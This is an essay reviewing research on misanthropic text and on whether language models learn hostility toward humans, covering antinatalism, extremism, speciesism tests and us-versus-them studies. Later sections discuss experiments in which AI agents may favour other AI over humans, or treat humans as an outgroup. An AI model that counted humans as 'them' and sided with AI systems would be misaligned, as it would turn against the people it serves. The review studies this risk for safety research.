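The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children until no humans are left, yet its writing is good-natured. In *These EXIT Times*, the movement's first newsletter, Knight (1991) predicted that wildlife would recover as the population shrank, and that human life would become more valuable as it became rarer. By phasing ourselves out, he wrote, "we are choosing a better life for all". The movement's home page has the motto "May we live long and die out".

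*Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (Häyry and Sukenick, 2024) defines antinatalism as the view that assigns a negative value to reproduction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a misanthropic argument for it from philanthropic ones, which are about the child. According to Huck's *Will antinatalism soon become the new normal?*, the writers David Benatar and Théophile de Giraud object that having a child imposes difficulty and death on it. Someone who accepts this objection wants no more humans to be born, for the sake of those who would otherwise exist.

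Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, argues against having children because of the harm they will do to others. He starts from the principle that we have a presumptive duty, one that holds unless something outweighs it, not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm. He then presents evidence that humans cause vast harm to each other, to animals and to the environment. He concludes that we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans, and that other considerations very rarely, if ever, outweigh it. A critic could accept all his evidence and still reject the principle, for example because a species that does great harm may also do great good.

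Benatar's argument probably deserves more attention than insults do from anyone worried about what models learn from text. "Humans are vermin" gives no reason to believe it, whereas any reader, human or not, could examine Benatar's evidence. But his conclusion is only about creating new humans. It doesn't imply that anyone may kill existing humans, and killing them would add to the harm he objects to.

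Other texts sound more extreme than their writers are. Grist's *Coronavirus is Earth's vaccine. We're the virus* takes its title from a tweet that spread widely when air pollution fell during the pandemic. The tweet's author later said it was meant to point out something positive in a dark situation, adding "I am NOT saying all humans should die." Grist thought most people who shared the tweet would agree with that statement. A corpus could therefore contain thousands of copies of a sentence that seems to welcome mass death, although hardly anyone who posted it wanted that.

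Euronews (2020) warned that such posts could still lead readers toward ecofascism, a far-right ideology that holds that humans overburden the planet and that some populations are more of a problem than others. Such readers would move from contempt for the species to contempt for particular groups, the reverse of the shift Shklar feared.

Few sources measure how much of this material exists. *Reflections of Antinatalist Currents of Thought on Social Media* analysed 217 "antinatalism" hashtags and 817 "childfree" hashtags in a study of Reddit, but many childfree people simply don't want children and have no complaint about humanity. Huck put the membership of Reddit's antinatalism forum at 46,000, a figure that is probably out of date. Neither source shows what share of a training corpus such texts make up.

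### Hatred of society

Since 2025, US authorities have used the category "nihilistic violent extremism" for a more dangerous kind of hostility. *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2026), the FBI director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, defines it as violence or threats in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that derive mainly from "a hatred of society at large". These extremists want to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. In November 2026 the news agency IANS (2026) reported that the FBI had more than 1,474 pending cases, up about 85% that year. This figure counts investigations, not attacks or convictions, and it could rise partly because investigators are applying a new label more often.

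The count would be a poor measure of misanthropy even if every suspect were guilty, because people can hate their society without hating humanity. Klippenstein's *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism* describes an Army report that defines the FBI's category as "hatred of humanity or society". In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, point out that a white supremacist can hate his society for being multicultural and hope to replace it with one he would love. They add that jihadists hate society for its religious pluralism, so the definition could fit most extremists.

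Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, argues for abandoning the category. No Lives Matter, one of the groups it covers, often describes itself as "misanthropic", as does Maniacs Murder Cult. Yet Clifford finds that both groups want civilization to collapse because they expect white supremacy to follow. In 2024, No Lives Matter publicly repudiated 764, a network that extorts children, partly because 764 did not follow No Lives Matter's version of neo-Nazi ideology. Members of 764 seem to want status within the network, sexual gratification, and violence for its own sake.

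Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue agree that the official definition is flawed, but think that some attackers do act out of misanthropy or a wish for notoriety, with no political aim. They linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to subcultures with these motives. In one, a 15-year-old girl in Wisconsin killed two people at a school and then herself. In her manifesto, she called humanity "filth" and gave personal and emotional reasons for the shooting.

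The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025 followed efilism, a form of antinatalism whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards. He believed the bombing would prevent future suffering, and he called nihilists "sociopathic". His case shows that an argument about suffering can accompany violence as well as a peaceful decision not to have children. Some writing does express murderous hatred of humankind, but the FBI's figure almost certainly exaggerates how many of its suspects share that hatred.

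### Human worth and human rank

Much favourable writing about humanity contains severe criticism of it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) opens by affirming the dignity of every member of the human family, then recalls barbarous acts, committed by humans, that had outraged "the conscience of mankind". Pico della Mirandola's humanist *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) praises humans for being free to choose what they become, including the freedom to sink to the level of beasts. Someone who counted only condemnations of human conduct could mistake both works for misanthropy.

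More text probably takes the importance of humans for granted. A newspaper may report that nobody was hurt in a barn fire that killed 10,000 hens. That sentence makes sense only if "nobody" means no human, though the reporter has not praised humans and may never have thought about how they compare with hens.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models recognize speciesism, or discrimination against animals because of their species, and consider it wrong. They gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as one praising the softness of a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but judged only 34% to be morally wrong. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from human writing that treats farming and hunting animals as normal, but they did not trace the cause.

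They also gave seven models a dilemma in which two boats are sinking and only one can be rescued. One boat carries humans and the other carries dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. The models nearly always saved the humans, even one human over 100 animals, and did so more consistently than American adults or children who had taken the same test.

These choices show how the models ranked humans and animals, but not whether they cared about humans. Suppose that a model values each human at *h* and each pig at *p*, and that these values add up. It will save one human and let 100 pigs drown if

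*h* > 100*p*

This is true if *h* is 1,000 and *p* is 1. It is also true if *h* is 0.001 and *p* is 0.000001, in which case the model barely cares about either, and if *h* is −0.001 and *p* is −1, in which case the model slightly dislikes humans and dislikes pigs much more. It would then also save 100 humans over one pig. The only answers were to save the first boat, save the second, or "can't decide", so a model could not choose to save neither. A better test of affection would measure what else a model would give up for a human when no animal was involved.

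Another set of dilemmas suggests that the ranking may depend on cognitive capacity rather than species. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked who should receive the only dose of a life-saving medicine, and described each patient as having high or low cognitive capacity. American participants favoured the human over the chimpanzee in every combination. All seven models were neutral when the human and chimpanzee had equal capacities. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five models favoured the chimpanzee and the other two were neutral. When both patients were human, nearly all the models strongly favoured the one with the higher capacity, whereas American participants did so only weakly.

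If models rank humans above pigs because humans are cleverer, then anything cleverer than humans would rank above them, and some humans would rank below others. Jotautaitė and colleagues treat this interpretation as tentative. The dilemmas emphasized cognitive capacity, which may have made the models give it more weight, and the published questionnaires may have been in the models' training data. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind those in use now.

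### Which humans the word "people" covers

A favourable attitude to "people" helps everyone only if the word covers everyone. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) tested whether it does in web text. They used word embeddings, a type of vector that researchers have also used to study dehumanizing language. They explain that a word's context is a clue to its meaning. For example, someone who reads that Joe boiled water in the "balak" for tea can guess that a balak is something like a kettle.

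Bailey and colleagues represented each word as a vector of 300 numbers, calculated from a 2017 Common Crawl archive of more than 630 billion words. "Scientist" had a cosine similarity of 0.767 with "researcher", 0.204 with "smart" and 0.036 with "instead".

They then listed 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", 38 words for women and 36 for men, and calculated the cosine similarity of each word for people to each word for women and each word for men. Words for people were closer to words for men than to words for women, by 0.017 on average. This difference is small on the cosine scale, but it is nearly half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.465), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. By comparison, an earlier study of embeddings found an effect of 1.24 for the association of science with men and the arts with women.

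The pattern also appeared, more weakly, with 538 trait words and 252 verbs for what people do or what is done to them. In the web text, words for men were about equally close to traits stereotypical of men and of women, while words for women were closer to traits stereotypical of women.

Bailey and colleagues found the same pattern after removing words such as "he" and "man", which could have caused the result because writers sometimes use them for people of either sex. Words for men were also not significantly more frequent in the corpus than words for women. The result held with vectors from a different algorithm and with vectors from a separate collection of biomedical text.

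The verbs more typical of men included "kill" and "cheat" as well as "honor", so web text could associate men with people in general while describing both unfavourably. The study shows who writers tend to have in mind when they write about people, which still matters for how people are treated. *Women are human too but not according to the internet*, Bailey's own summary in TheScienceBreaker, points out that the "human" in "human rights" needs to include everyone. A model that learned to prevent harm to "people" mostly from examples about men might be slower to recognise harm to women. This failure would be much milder than that of Bayer, the paediatrician who denied that disabled children were human, but harder to notice.

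Bailey and colleagues left race and nationality for later research, so their results don't show whether the word "people" is also closer to some nations than to others. Their vectors also give each word one fixed position, whereas a modern language model represents a word differently depending on the sentence, so the bias may take a different form there.

### Who "we" are

Many critics of humanity include themselves in the criticism. Knight wants to phase "ourselves" out, the viral tweet reads "We're the virus", and Benatar argues that "we" have a duty. Nobody seems to have counted how often writers do this, and some prefer "humans" or "people". But "we" is the natural word for a human author because it accurately includes the author.

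Whether a critic of humanity writes "we" or "they" affects what the criticism means. Someone who writes "we are ruining the planet" accepts a share of the blame and would have to help put things right. She is also writing to other humans, usually because she hopes they will behave better. Similarly, a woman who says "we're hopeless with money" about her family may be trying to get them to save, whereas a bank manager who says "they're hopeless with money" is probably about to refuse them a loan.

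Criticism of this kind also assumes that humans could meet a moral standard. People don't usually accuse foxes of violating chickens' rights, because they don't expect foxes to know any better. Benatar's argument about duty depends on humans being able to recognise a duty and act on it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to end, but it relies on people choosing to give up parenthood largely for the benefit of other species, which implies a fairly high opinion of them.

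When a language model continues a human author's essay, it can write "we humans never learn", and "we" keeps its ordinary meaning. An AI assistant speaking for itself can't truthfully say this. It would have to say "humans never learn" or "you never learn", so it would no longer be sharing the blame and might be hinting at a comparison with something that does learn.

An outsider who calls humans "they" instead of "we" could still hold them to the same moral standard and want them to live up to their own ideals. But human authors often leave this hope unstated because their readers share it. A model could therefore learn from their writing that humans keep failing without also learning to want them to succeed. Whether models do so is an empirical question that the Chirpers' posts, with their clusters of praise and criticism, don't settle.

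The proposed remedy changes most when the speaker is an AI. When Knight says that we should stop having children, he asks for a sacrifice that he and his readers would share, and each volunteer decides only for herself. An AI that said humans should stop having children would be proposing a sacrifice that only others would make, and if it had power over them, the proposal could sound like a threat. Benatar's argument does not imply that an AI may enforce its conclusion. That would require a further premise, for instance that anyone may use force to stop people from having children when they have a duty not to, and most humans would reject this premise. His principle applies to any species that causes vast amounts of harm, not only to humans. If AI systems caused harm on that scale, a similar principle would count against creating more of them.

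## What could a model learn from text in which groups attack each other?

A model trained on a forum thread in which natives insult immigrants could learn that words like "crime" often appear near "immigrants". That association would bias it against immigrants, but we couldn't infer from it how the model views humans in general.

The model could instead learn that writers praise whoever they call "us" and disparage whoever they call "them". This pattern would also apply to groups the thread never mentioned. It would produce hostility toward humanity as a whole only if "them" meant all humans, which would require a speaker who was not part of humanity.

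The model could instead learn a general malicious character, someone who likes hurting people and picks on immigrants because they are within reach. A model that wrote as this character would be hostile to everyone. Researchers who grade models for "evil" look for something like this. The grading instructions in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) describe responses that seek to make humans suffer and "oppose humanity with malicious intent".

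The table shows how each lesson should change what the model writes about different people.

| What the model learned | Immigrants | A group the thread never mentioned | "Us" | Humans in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations with immigrants | Worse | No change | No change | No change |
| Favouring "us" over "them" | Worse if they are "them" | Worse if they are "them" | Better | No change, unless humans are "them" |
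| General malice | Worse | Worse | Probably worse | Worse |

A model could also learn a mixture of these.

### Predicting a hateful author

A model that continues a hateful thread may only be predicting what its participants would write, much as a novelist can write a bigot's dialogue without sharing his views. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on social bias in models, points out that models learn to predict text whether or not it is true, and infers that they are likely to absorb prejudices from it. But a model could learn a prejudice as something that certain people say, without adopting it.

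*Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?* (2024) extracted sentiments between nationalities, religions and races from models including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared them with surveys of people. The correlations were all positive, and usually above .3 for nationalities. A correlation of .3 is modest, but the results suggest that a model can represent what each side of a quarrel feels about the other, even though nobody could sincerely take both sides.

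One way to tell whether a model has adopted a view or only learned to predict it is to check whether the view appears when the prompt doesn't call for it, such as complaints about immigrants in a cake recipe.

Even a model that adopted a hateful author's view might not become hostile to humanity, because such authors are human and usually loyal to other humans. But the model might learn their hatred better than their loyalty, because they express the hatred openly and often leave the loyalty behind it unstated.

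### How 77 models completed "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of the us-and-them pattern. The researchers had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". After discarding very short or repetitive sentences, they had at least 1,000 of each kind per model. Many chatbots would not complete a bare fragment, so the researchers showed them a random sentence from the web and asked for a new sentence with the required opening.

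A classifier based on a language model called RoBERTa then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Ten other scoring methods gave broadly similar results. For each model, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

log odds of a positive sentence = α + β₁ × (1 for "We are", 0 for "They are") + β₂ × word variety + β₃ × length

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising *e* to the power β₁ gives an odds ratio, which is 1 if both openings are equally likely to lead to a positive sentence. Hu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 ingroup solidarity. They use a matching equation for negative sentences to measure outgroup hostility, this time coding "They are" as 1.

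| Source of the sentences | Odds ratio for positive "We are" sentences | Odds ratio for negative "They are" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models given only the opening words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Human text from four training corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 12 models before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
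| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Of the 56 models that completed the bare openings, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Together, the models slightly exaggerated the pattern in human text, but individually, 44 did not differ significantly from the human average on solidarity, and 42 did not on hostility. One would expect this if a model with no other context imitates a typical author.

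Odds ratios can make the hostility seem greater than it was. The 2023 preprint by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, which has the same title, gives the underlying figures. About 48% of the 56 models' "We are" sentences were positive and 12% were negative, compared with 32% and 22% of their "They are" sentences. So the models wrote more positive than negative sentences about "them", though by a smaller margin than about "us".

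A model with a higher hostility ratio can produce a smaller share of negative "They are" sentences. Gemma-7B had a ratio of 8.42, among the highest in the study, because only 2% of its "We are" sentences were negative, compared with about 15% of its "They are" sentences. OPT-IML-30B had a ratio of only 2.57, but 38% of its "They are" sentences were negative.

### What the completions can distinguish

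The counts are evidence that these models don't usually write with malice toward everyone. A character who hated everyone would be unlikely to write more positive than negative sentences about other people. The ratios alone couldn't show this, because a model that wrote about "us" and "them" with equal hostility would score 1, and so would a model that wrote about both with equal kindness.

Separating the us-and-them pattern from associations with particular groups is harder. The prompts name no group, so hostility toward immigrants, for example, can't directly explain the results, but a model might complete "They are" as if it referred to whichever group is attacked most in its training text. In a small additional test, the researchers gave the smallest GPT-2 model openings such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are". They also tested men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students,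 but not humans, and got ratios in line with the original ones. This suggests a pattern that applies to many groups, at least in that model.

Tone is also a rough measure of attitude. The classifier labelled a sentence in which "we" apologised for an inconvenience as negative, although apologising doesn't imply disliking one's own group. The word "they" also doesn't always refer to a rival group, or even to people.

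The experiments with partisan tweets provide better evidence about what a model learns from hostile text. The researchers trained 12 models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on posts by US Republicans or Democrats. One model trained on Republican posts generated the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The sentence attacks a named group, but it presumably also expresses concern for America.

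If the tweets had mainly taught general malice, the models should have become harsher about everyone. The preprint's regression allows a rough check. After training, the odds of a negative sentence rose by a factor of about 7.2 for "They are" (2.13 × 3.40) and 2.1 for "We are". The odds of a positive sentence fell by more than half for "They are" (a factor of 0.41) but hardly changed for "We are" (0.41 × 2.48, or about 1.02).

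So the models mostly became harsher about "them". The rise in negative sentences about "us" is weak evidence of general malice, because partisans often complain on their own side's behalf, for example that "we are being lied to". Hostile text therefore seems to have strengthened the us-and-them pattern much more than any contempt for people in general. The models also learned who the enemy was, so this pattern grew along with hostile associations with particular groups.

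Hu and colleagues then removed sentences from the tweets and trained the smallest GPT-2 model again. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", lowered the bias only slightly. Removing all of either kind lowered it further. Removing both kinds entirely lowered the bias to about the original model's level or below, and the preference for "us" nearly disappeared.

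This is strong evidence that the training text caused the bias, although the researchers chose which sentences to remove using much the same features, pronouns and tone, that they used to measure the result. It also shows that groups' praise of themselves contributes to the bias, and a developer who filtered out every insult would still leave that praise in the text.

### From completions to conversations

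Chatbots usually showed less of these biases than base models. GPT-4's ratios were 1.04 for solidarity and 1.00 for hostility, so it showed almost no bias in the laboratory. When the researchers compared related models with and without further training on human preferences, they found that this training tended to reduce both biases.

They then examined 25,395 sentences from two collections of real conversations, one with ChatGPT and the other with 25 different models. The gap appeared there too, and users were more hostile to "them" than the chatbots were. Hu and colleagues suggest that biased requests from users may have influenced the replies. Some of the gap could also come from ordinary writing tasks. A chatbot drafting a company's advertisement will write "We are proud" because the customer wants it to, so the phrase is weak evidence of whom the chatbot prefers.

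Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, repeated the test with ten Chinese models and found both biases in all of them. Written Chinese has one word for a female "they" and another for a male or mixed "they". Both refer to "them", so a preference for "us" can't explain why a model would treat the two words differently. This helps to separate the us-and-them pattern from associations with particular groups.

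The base models did treat them differently, with odds of writing a negative sentence 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the female "they". These models had apparently learned something unfavourable about women in addition to the general preference for "us". The study also tested one model, Qwen3-8B, with prompts that named 240 Chinese social groups. The model showed the usual biases for most categories of group, though not always significantly, but it showed the reverse for ethnic groups. Liu and colleagues suspect that safety training had made the model more careful about ethnicity. Whatever the cause, what a model has learned about a particular kind of group can override its general preference for "us".

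A later version, *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026), adds that training models to follow instructions often reduced the difference in tone, but differences in toxicity were more persistent. A model's average tone can therefore be polite even if some of its responses are abusive.

### Later models and assigned identities

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, tested five newer models, including GPT-4.1, Grok-3.0 and Llama-3.1. GPT-4.1 scored the models' sentences from 0 to 100 for favouring the ingroup or disparaging the outgroup, and its scores differed from human ones by 12.6 points on average. GPT-4.1's own sentences scored 85 for solidarity with "us" and 45 for hostility to "them", while Llama-3.1's scored 53 and 64.

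Hostility depended heavily on the political identity the model was given. GPT-4.1's hostility score rose from 45 to 87 when the researchers told it to consider itself a conservative, and to 69 when they told it to consider itself a liberal. This fits the model predicting what such people would say, perhaps with some caricature. Naming the opposing party as the target raised hostility by a further 8% to 9% on average across the models. When the prompt gave no political identity, the words most closely associated with "they" included "lovely", "multicolored" and "bobbing", which don't sound like descriptions of a hated outgroup.

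Prama and colleagues also found much less bias in OLMoE, a small open model, and attributed this to its training corpus, which they describe as free of social media. Their explanation would fit the experiments with tweets, but it is uncertain because the corpus included a general collection of web pages and OLMoE differs from the other models in size and design.

Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, found that models given a social identity were as biased against the outgroup as they were in favour of the ingroup. They could offset a model's initial bias against conservatives by having it take a conservative's perspective. If an instruction can so easily change which side a model takes, the hostility probably doesn't belong to a fixed character who hates everyone.

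There is some evidence that solidarity and hostility can depend on partly different connections inside a language model. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimated which connections mattered most for positive sentences about "us" and which for negative ones about "them". The two sets of 300 connections overlapped by 76% in the smallest GPT-2 model but only 33% in Llama-3 8B. Chance would produce an overlap of less than 1%, so the two tendencies share some connections in both models.

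So a model could perhaps lose some of its loyalty to "us" and keep its hostility to "them", which would make it less reassuring that hateful authors are loyal to other humans. The study did not produce such a model. Its method is approximate, and disabling the important connections also damaged the models' general language ability. Prama and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the models have social identities of their own.

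### Whose feelings a model thinks are strong

*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) measured how models rate people's emotions, rather than whether they praise or insult groups. The researchers told a model to be, for example, a white person, and showed it a short account, such as "I felt sad when I received job rejections", by someone of a stated race. The model then rated how strongly that person had felt the emotion, usually from 0 to 100. The researchers used 6,050 real accounts and varied the race, nationality and religion given for both the model and the writer.

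The researchers averaged the ratings for each combination of identities and converted the averages to standard deviations above or below the overall mean. The empathy gap is the average score when both people belong to the same group, minus the average when they don't. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.73 for race, 2.40 for nationality and 1.97 for religion. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.66 for race, 0.33 for nationality and −0.19 for religion, and the religion figure is within the range expected by chance.

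A gap of two standard deviations could amount to only a few points, because the units describe the spread among these averages, which may all be close together. The conversion also removes the overall mean, so a model that attributed little feeling to anyone could have the same gap as one that attributed deep feelings to everyone. The measure can therefore detect favouritism but not coldness toward all humans.

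The result may also reflect accurate prediction. People tend to empathise less with outsiders, so a model told to be a white person may be accurately portraying someone with that bias. But Hou and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave lower ratings overall to members of minority groups, which is harder to explain by a preference for "us" alone and may reflect associations with those groups.

However, a model can hold strong stereotypes about people without rating them much worse overall. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings of speakers' social class differed by about 46 points on average between two varieties of Dutch, in the stereotypical direction. Its favourability ratings differed by only 6 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

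### Groups and humanity in the same model

No published study appears to have compared a model's completions about named groups with its completions about "humans" or "humanity". Researchers could easily do this with the models trained on partisan tweets, by prompting them with openings such as "Democrats are", "Immigrants are", "Humans are" and "Humanity is" and scoring how harsh the completions are before and after training. If only the completions about political opponents became harsher, the models would have learned associations or an us-and-them pattern. If those about humans became equally harsh, general malice would be a better explanation.

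The researchers would need to read the sentences as well as score their tone, since a sentence like "Humans are mammals" expresses no opinion. They would also have to vary the speaker, because someone who says "we humans" is describing their own group, while someone who says "those humans" is describing another.

A model's negative associations with many groups don't establish its attitude toward humanity as a whole. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) found that models trained on a single language had mainly negative associations with most of the groups it examined, which included both religious people and atheists, and both capitalists and socialists. Multilingual models had a more even balance of positive and negative associations. These models are old, and even those with the most negative associations might have written warmly about humanity.

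*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) comes somewhat closer to the question. It tested how models judge people's motives, using a story about a whistleblower. Four leading models rated the motives of a whistleblower who reported wrongdoing as kinder and less competitive than human respondents did, and rated his wish to help others 0.59 to 1.59 scale points higher. But when the whistleblower stayed silent, the model that the study examined first rated every motive lower than humans did, including his wish to help others.

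A model that had absorbed contempt for people from its training text should have been more suspicious of the whistleblower than humans were. The result is only weak evidence against general malice in these models, because a man who reports wrongdoing is unusually easy to admire.

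## Could a model draw the line between "us" and "them" around humans?

A model that favours "us" over "them" could turn against humanity without learning any new hostility, just by counting AI systems as "us" and humans as "them". A model that had picked up contempt for immigrants would have to extend that contempt to billions of other people before it threatened everyone. Changing who counts as "us" is therefore the most direct way for hostility between human groups to become hostility toward humans in general.

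But hardly any human author has written as an outsider to humanity. Nationalists and sectarians write as members of some human group, and text in which "we" means machines comes mainly from fiction and, more recently, from AI systems. A model could draw the line around humans this way only if it has learned a general rule about group membership and can apply it to a group that hardly anyone in its training text belonged to.

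### Taking sides over nothing

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes to make people discriminate. In his minimal-group experiments, he divided participants into two groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each participant then shared out rewards between other people, knowing little more than which group each one belonged to. Participants favoured their own group, although they gained nothing by it themselves. Some even gave their own group less than they could have in order to put it further ahead. Such a person would choose 7 points for a groupmate and 1 for an outsider over 19 for the groupmate and 25 for the outsider.

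*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) reports that other researchers have since replicated the result across cultures and ages. It also describes a refinement by the psychologist John Turner and colleagues, who held that people discriminate by group only when the situation brings the group to mind.

A minimal group has no reputation, so a bias against it can't come from anything bad a participant has heard about its members. This makes minimal groups useful for testing language models, because their training data is very unlikely to contain anything negative about a group labeled only "Group B".

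### Sixty-four agents and thirteen columns

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave a version of Tajfel's task to 64 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns, which set how many points each of two recipients got. Column 7 treated the two equally, and lower-numbered columns increasingly favoured the first recipient. If the recipients came from different groups, the one from the agent's own group was listed first. The agent received no points from its own choice.

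The three families of payoffs differed in how much the other group lost when an agent favoured its own. The table lists the points for the agent's groupmate first.

| Payoff family | Other side's loss per point gained | Column 7 | Column 1 | Average column, both groups AI | Average column, other group human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | About 2 | 0 and 0 | 12 and −21 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
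| Equal-penalty | 1 | 12 and 12 | 18 and 6 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | About ½ | −2 and −2 | 19 and −14 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents' choices averaged between 6.5 and 7.1, close to an even split. When the recipients came from different groups and every agent was an AI, the average fell well below 7 in all three families. In the equal-penalty family, the average choice gave about 15 points to the groupmate and 9 to the outsider. In the half-penalty family, one agent chose column 1, which took 14 points from the outsider. Its stated reason was to support its own group member the most.

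The bias vanished when the researchers said that the other group was entirely human. The agents then split the points about as evenly between the groups as within them. But the bias could return when agents doubted that the other group was really human.

### What the even splits could mean

Wang and colleagues think the model absorbed the bias from human social data and also learned a norm protecting humans, which applies only when it believes it is dealing with them. Both claims are plausible, but the experiment can't establish either, because all the agents ran on one model and the researchers did not vary its training data. Hu and colleagues provide some support for the claim about human data, since they made models more biased by training them on partisan tweets, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment for the protective norm.

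It is also unclear whether the agents thought of themselves as AI. The published task prompt addresses each one as a numbered student in Group A or Group B, and the agents' profiles describe pupils at a boarding school. An agent playing a schoolboy might have counted himself as human. In that case, describing the other group as human would have given the two groups something in common, and no special norm would be needed to explain the even split. If this explanation is right, the favouritism should return if the researchers tell the agents plainly that they are AI.

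Post-training may instead have taught the model to defer to people, whichever group it places itself in. If so, a base model from the same family should favour its own group over humans, while the post-trained model should not. If the base model also treated humans fairly, the model more likely learned that norm from human text.

The mention of humans might also have made the task look like a test of fairness. If so, agents might be just as even-handed toward a group of orphans or endangered animals, and might still favour AI in tasks that don't obviously involve fairness, such as deciding whose answer to believe.

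Finally, the model may have been imitating a human participant. According to *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people in experimental games tend to be less generous to AI than to other people. A model that imitated them should therefore favour humans over AI. The agents in Wang's experiment treated the two groups alike, which counts against this explanation unless the agents took everyone involved to be human.

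Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, came close to running the missing experiment. They told 12 open models that they were AI assistants taking part in a study with other AI assistants and humans. Each model then answered questions after seeing seven other participants give the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This rose to 17.4% when the seven were labelled as AI assistants. When they were labelled as humans, it was 11.8%, not significantly different from the rate without labels.

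The models trusted other AI systems slightly more than usual but did not significantly discount humans. They discounted outsiders much more when the researchers divided participants into arbitrary blue and green groups. The models then followed a wrong majority of their own colour 16.4% of the time, and one of the other colour only 4.2% of the time. That gap was about 12 percentage points, compared with about 6 between AI systems and humans.

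Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' lenient treatment of humans. Training that rewards deference to human input may cancel the usual distrust of outsiders. Or the models may have treated unlabelled participants as human anyway, so adding the label changed little. In that case, the comparison with unlabelled participants is not evidence of a protective norm, and the 6-point gap better measures how the models treated the two groups.

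Even that gap may not reflect loyalty. A model could follow other AI assistants because they seem better at chemistry. The gap also seems to depend on the models answering quickly. When the researchers asked them to reason step by step first, only the arbitrary colours still had a significant effect.

### Whether agents are loyal or just following the group

Sociologists call the tendency to prefer people like oneself homophily. Lee tested six small open models for it in simulated societies of 20 agents, divided into groups called Kappa and Tilon. Over 500 turns, agents met in random pairs and chose to compliment, criticise, cooperate with or gossip to each other, propose an alliance, or stay neutral. The agents showed no group bias when the labels were hidden, but all six models treated groupmates better when the labels were visible.

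In one example, an agent with the personality "diplomatic and fair" gave an outsider a plain greeting, then complimented a groupmate on the next turn, although it trusted both equally. Agents did not criticize or gossip more when labels became visible. They showed bias by withholding warmth from outsiders, which is milder than hostility but added up to a lasting difference in trust.

Lee attributes the pattern to human-written training text but did not vary that text. The agents had only a made-up label in common. The simulation contained no humans, so it does not show that AI agents prefer each other because they are AI.

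Part of the favouritism in such experiments may come from the task. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran a points game with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In one version, an agent split ten points between a groupmate and an outsider and could keep none for itself, much as in Wang's experiment. Twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favoured the groupmate based on the label alone, typically by about 6 points more than when the labels were hidden. When agents could keep points for themselves, the effect shrank to about 2 points. For GPT-4o mini, the model Wang and colleagues used, it fell from 2.7 points to 1.5.

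Chen suggests that a model is drawn to act out its group membership when choosing between two groups costs it nothing, and that adding a cost mostly stops this. The prompt's wording also mattered. Deleting a sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing cut the share of ten-to-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. Wang and colleagues' prompt contained a similar sentence.

Newer models may not have the bias when given only a label. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly in both versions of Chen's game. A result from GPT-4o mini is therefore weak evidence about how current models would treat people.

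Chen also found that how agents had seen their group behave mattered more than the group label once giving had a cost. Most models favoured their own group after ten rounds in which its members had favoured each other. But when Chen scripted the earlier rounds so that everyone treated both groups equally, favouritism fell to about zero, and it reversed when the agent's own group had favoured the other group. This happened with all 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had seemed indifferent to groups.

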